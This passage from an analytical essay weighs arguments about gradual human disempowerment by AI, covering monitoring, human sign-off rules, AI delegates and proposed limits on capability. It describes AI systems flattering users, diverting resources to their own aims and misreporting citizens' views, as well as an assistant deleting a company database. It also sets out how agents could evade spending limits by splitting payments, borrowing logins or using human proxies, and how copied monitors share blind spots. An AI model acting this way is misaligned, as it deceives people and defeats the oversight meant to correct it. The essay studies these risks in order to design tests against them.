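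A simple calculation supports him up to a point. Suppose each new generation of AI takes on more complex work, which would raise the number of harmful errors by half without alignment research. If the research removes 40 per cent of these errors, they fall to 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their previous level. If it removes 30 per cent, they rise to 1.05 times that level. They stay level only if it removes exactly a third, so the middle state is indeed unstable. But at 0.9 per generation, errors take 22 generations to fall to a tenth of their starting level, and companies could hand over most of their work to AI in that time.

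The middle state could also last for commercial reasons. One of Davidson's critics expects a large trade-off between safety and performance, so companies might deploy less aligned AI because it earned more, even if they knew how to build well-aligned AI. More research would then help only if it made the safer system cheaper or better. Davidson accepts that competition could push people to hand over power to misaligned AI, and this is probably the point on which the two sides agree most.

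Displacement would make partial misalignment more dangerous. A commenter points out that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large share of their citizens, and suggests this is because the governments needed them. If AIs with equally bad aims ran the economy, they might not need people.

### The case Davidson makes against himself

Davidson also tries to build the best version of the argument he doubts. It starts from a world with about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models. The AI doesn't seek power but isn't fully aligned, and anyone who uses it gains a large advantage over those who don't.

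Users adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. They decide that an AI is entitled to pursue its own projects some of the time, or that AI is humanity's rightful successor, or that the distant future isn't their concern. People who disagree use less AI and start fewer AI companies, so they control less of the economy each year. Sellers notice that customers dislike being told about the long-term risks, so they offer systems that play down those risks. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that does a little for its owner and diverts more than 99 per cent of the resources to its own aims.

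Leaders fail to stop displacement because there are hundreds of them, they don't expect to die, and they have come to believe that nothing is going wrong. Rival countries also can't verify each other's promises. To verify country B's promises, country A's AI would have to inspect everything that went into B's AI. B won't allow that, because the inspector might report B's secrets to A. B can't check whether the inspector is trustworthy without inspecting it first.

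In his most demanding version, researchers have solved alignment. Companies could sell truthful AI but don't, because it embarrasses them and customers prefer flattery. In time they stop admitting this even to themselves, and their own staff lose access to truthful systems. A few people still have access and invest well, but they own less than 1 per cent of the world's wealth and would lose a vote on how to use the rest.

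Davidson found this argument more persuasive than he had expected, but he still thought the outcome was not very likely. People can check many of an AI's answers, so developers have to train it to be truthful about those, and it may then also be truthful in answers people can't check. Employees at AI companies would also badly want an honest system for their own use. Large cultural changes often depend on older generations dying, and advanced medicine might make that happen much less.

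The Claude study partly supports the story about flattery, because users liked the potentially disempowering conversations but the preference model did not favour such answers. Honest advice would also have to influence the people who received it, and another commenter notes that political leaders already appoint bad advisers when good ones are available.

Being rich may not protect a person's judgment. One of the paper's authors gives the example of Elon Musk, whose thinking is influenced by anonymous social media accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no money. Davidson replies that ideas from these accounts have probably reduced Musk's influence somewhat, which is a reason for others not to copy him.

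A different commenter expects AI to make this kind of influence easier to resist. The French court read Voltaire, despite his hostility to it, because no writer on its side was as witty. If AI can make content about as engaging as people can tolerate, groups that spend 1 per cent of the money could match the appeal of those that spend 99 per cent, and readers could choose the message they preferred.

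### Waiting until the problem shows

Davidson argues that society can leave much of this work until later. A coup or an AI takeover may be over before people can react, and someone powerful would be fighting to make it succeed. Gradual disempowerment would give people years to see what was happening, and they would have AI systems to help them. They would also have a strong reason to act if everyone stood to lose.

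In the early stages, though, hardly anyone may feel that they are losing. 80,000 Hours points out that the first leaders to adopt AI succeed. A trading firm makes money or a politician wins elections, and that success encourages rivals to follow. People might not have the strong reason to act that Davidson relies on until they have lost the ability to act.

Mowshowitz considers asking an aligned AI how to prevent disempowerment a reasonable plan of last resort, but he worries that people will take irreversible steps first, such as making very powerful models available to everyone. He quotes the researcher known as davidad, who guesses that an irrecoverable loss of control could be one to five years away and human extinction ten to twenty. By those estimates, people could live for 5 to 19 years in a world that still looked survivable after they had lost the ability to regain control.

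Davidson's advice to wait is reasonable for most of the economy if Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace, but reckless if davidad is right. Some preparation is worth doing under either view, because nobody can do it afterwards. For example, an agency that hasn't recorded how well its staff decide claims without AI can't measure this ten years later. Keeping such records also costs far less than slowing adoption.

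### Making decisions, or getting good outcomes

Davidson says he cares much more about whether decisions are good for people, or are what people would have wanted, than about who makes them. Kulveit and colleagues also care about results, but they think good results have depended on people helping to produce them.

The ambulance system shows what each view leaves out. Suppose the councillors decide to shorten the longest waits instead of the average. If the AI moves ambulances to the outlying villages the next day, the council has more control than it had when it placed them itself. If the ambulances stay where they are, the council was getting good outcomes only because its goal happened to match the system's. Before the decision, both situations would have looked the same, with an average wait of 8 minutes.

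People are in control if the outcome would have been different had they wanted something different. Counting decisions or measuring satisfaction is not enough to establish this. The definition is close to formal measures of power, which are based on what a person could achieve under many possible goals. A council could test for control cheaply by asking for a different balance between villages and town centre in one district for a month and checking whether waiting times change as requested.

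An AI that shaped the councillors' wishes would pass the test easily. If it had persuaded them that villagers don't mind waiting, they would never ask for the change. For the test to work, their wishes have to be based on sources the system doesn't control, such as complaints that villagers send directly to the council.

80,000 Hours allows that people might one day be happy to leave the future to AI systems they consider worthy descendants, or might flourish in a society that benevolent AI manages. But it warns that people could hand over control unintentionally, in a way few would endorse. Some of their successors might not be conscious. People could exercise control by deliberately handing it over, but only if they knew what they were giving up and could have refused.

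### Checking what AI has done

People can safely hand over to AI systems only if they can find out whether those systems are doing what they asked. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models indicate that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

Human reviewers have limits. Even the professional statisticians in the Claude Code trial mostly followed an agent whose preferences came from a coin flip. Organisations can use a second AI system to monitor the first, which is faster and cheaper than using a person. If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of serious problems, and their misses are independent, only 1 per cent of the problems get past both. If the second monitor is a copy of the first, it may miss exactly the same problems, in which case 10 per cent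 still get past both.

This is a bigger problem for Davidson than for Mowshowitz. The case for handing over control depends on strong evidence that AI is aligned, and Davidson says he would want that evidence first. If checking becomes harder while AI becomes more useful, companies will be tempted to hand over control based on good results alone.

### How likely is it?

The published probabilities are opinions, and no one has a method for deriving them from data. In 2024 Andrew Critch, who first described the production web, put the danger from such a gradual industrial process at about 50 per cent. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

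The two figures are hard to compare. Davidson's is a ratio, so it is compatible with almost any absolute probability. If the alternatives have a 40 per cent chance, his case has a 4 per cent chance, and if they have a 5 per cent chance, his has 0.5 per cent. His case also excludes every scenario in which AI is somewhat misaligned or a small group keeps power. Those scenarios cover most of what could go wrong for ordinary people, so a low estimate for his case gives citizens no reason to feel safe.

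### Requiring people in decisions

Kulveit and colleagues suggest rules requiring human oversight of key decisions, and Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation. The main drawback is the extra labour and time. If caseworkers at the benefits office also had to decide a tenth of the claims in full, the office's yearly cost would triple from $300,000 to $900,000, though that is still 15 per cent of the cost of an all-human service.

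A public office can accept this if its government chooses to. The shipping company can't unless its rivals face the same rule, and rivals in another country may not. Even then, Mowshowitz doubts that human reviewers would add much. Reviewers have good reason to approve the AI's decisions if they know that it decides better than they do and that their employer may replace them for slowing it down.

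Regulators would learn very little from counting human signatures. A rule requiring human sign-off is working if reviewers catch planted errors and the organisation corrects the decisions in time. The share of planted errors caught and corrected should not fall as the AI improves, even when the errors are as subtle as those a better system makes.

Requiring human involvement at a few important points may also be more useful than requiring it in every transaction. The council doesn't need to approve each ambulance journey, but people should decide what the system is for, whether to renew it and who may change its instructions. Davidson objects to keeping people in ordinary decisions, but still wants a human to be the ultimate owner of any company that AI runs, unless there is strong evidence that the AI is deeply aligned. Requiring people only at this level would be far less of a burden and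 would keep most of the benefit of delegation.

### Limiting what AI may do alone

Regulators could also restrict which actions AI systems take without permission, such as moving money, signing contracts or owning assets. Waiting for permission slows work down, which does the most harm in the most competitive markets. AI systems could also evade the limits. If a system needs approval for any purchase above $10,000, it can make eleven purchases of $1,000 instead, so the limit has to apply to the total. An AI that may not hold assets can find a person to hold them on its behalf, and Mowshowitz expects that many people would agree to do so.

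An inspector could check whether the limits hold, which companies' written policies won't show, by instructing a test agent to exceed its limit in a controlled way, for example by splitting a payment or borrowing another employee's login, and recording how often the controls stop it. The PocketOS assistant would have failed such a test before it could delete the company's database. For a whole economy, a better measure would be how much money AI systems move without an identifiable person who is responsible for them and able to stop them. If that amount falls at home but grows abroad, the rule has only moved the activity.

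Strict limits could also do harm. If AI makes better decisions than people in some field, limiting its autonomy keeps worse decisions in place. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. Limits are easier to defend for irreversible actions, such as deleting records or firing a weapon, than for easily reversed ones, such as changing a bus timetable.

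### AI delegates for citizens

An AI delegate would follow politics on a citizen's behalf, read draft laws, and argue for what that person wants. Kulveit and colleagues suggest delegates to help people keep up with institutions that have become too fast and complex for them. Davidson likes the idea for a similar reason, and thinks many oversight problems might disappear if everyone had an AI that actively represented their political interests.

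Delegates would require computing power, and their owners would have to give up a great deal of privacy, since a delegate has to know what its owner cares about. Delegates could also widen existing inequalities. For example, a company could run ten thousand capable systems on a single planning dispute, while a resident might have one free assistant from a firm that does business with the company.

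Errors are a further problem if most delegates run on the same model, because the errors may favour the same side. Suppose 48 per cent of citizens support a proposal, and delegates misreport 5 per cent of their owners' views. If supporters and opponents are misreported at the same rate, reported support is 48.2 per cent and the proposal still fails. If delegates misreport only opponents, again 5 per cent of them, reported support is 50.6 per cent and it passes. No single citizen would see anything unusual, and each delegate would be right at least 95 per cent of the time.

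Delegates are working if they report what people think and if people's instructions change decisions. Researchers could ask a random sample of citizens for their views in person, before the delegates discuss the issue with them, and compare the answers with what the delegates report. They could also give volunteers' delegates randomly chosen positions on a minor local question and test whether those positions affect the final decision. If officials received millions of well-argued submissions but made the same decision they would have made without them, the delegates would be representing citizens without giving them any influence.

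### Agreed limits on capability

In the newest proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggest that AI companies limit AI itself by agreeing on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This view is closer to that of Kulveit and colleagues than to Davidson's.

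Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If p were always one in eight, the perplexity would be 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Developers measure the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, before the training that teaches a model to write code or follow instructions.

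That later training is the main weakness of perplexity as a measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argues that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that relying on it would push companies towards more of the later training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as for the best models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would stretch two years of progress to a little under four. Ivanov thinks a cap could slow progress by half at most, and isn't sure that the result would apply to those companies.

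In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes perplexity as one measure among several. This seems right, because rivals and regulators can compare the scores that companies publish, even if those scores are a poor basis for a legal limit.

The drawbacks of a limit would include slower progress in medicine and science, and lost business for a company whose rivals don't comply. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In the example of the two AI companies, those details determine how long a company can hide its cheating and therefore whether the company gains from it.

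Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which suggests a better indicator than perplexity. Before companies cross each threshold, independent testers could have models attempt forbidden actions in a controlled setting and record the share that monitors catch. The limits are working if that share holds steady or rises from one threshold to the next. If it falls and companies keep crossing thresholds anyway, the limits aren't restraining them.

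Limiting how capable the best models can become would not prevent most displacement, even if companies obeyed the limit, because employers could keep replacing people with models below it. For example, the shipping company needs a system that can choose its contracts and answer within ten minutes, which doesn't require superintelligence.
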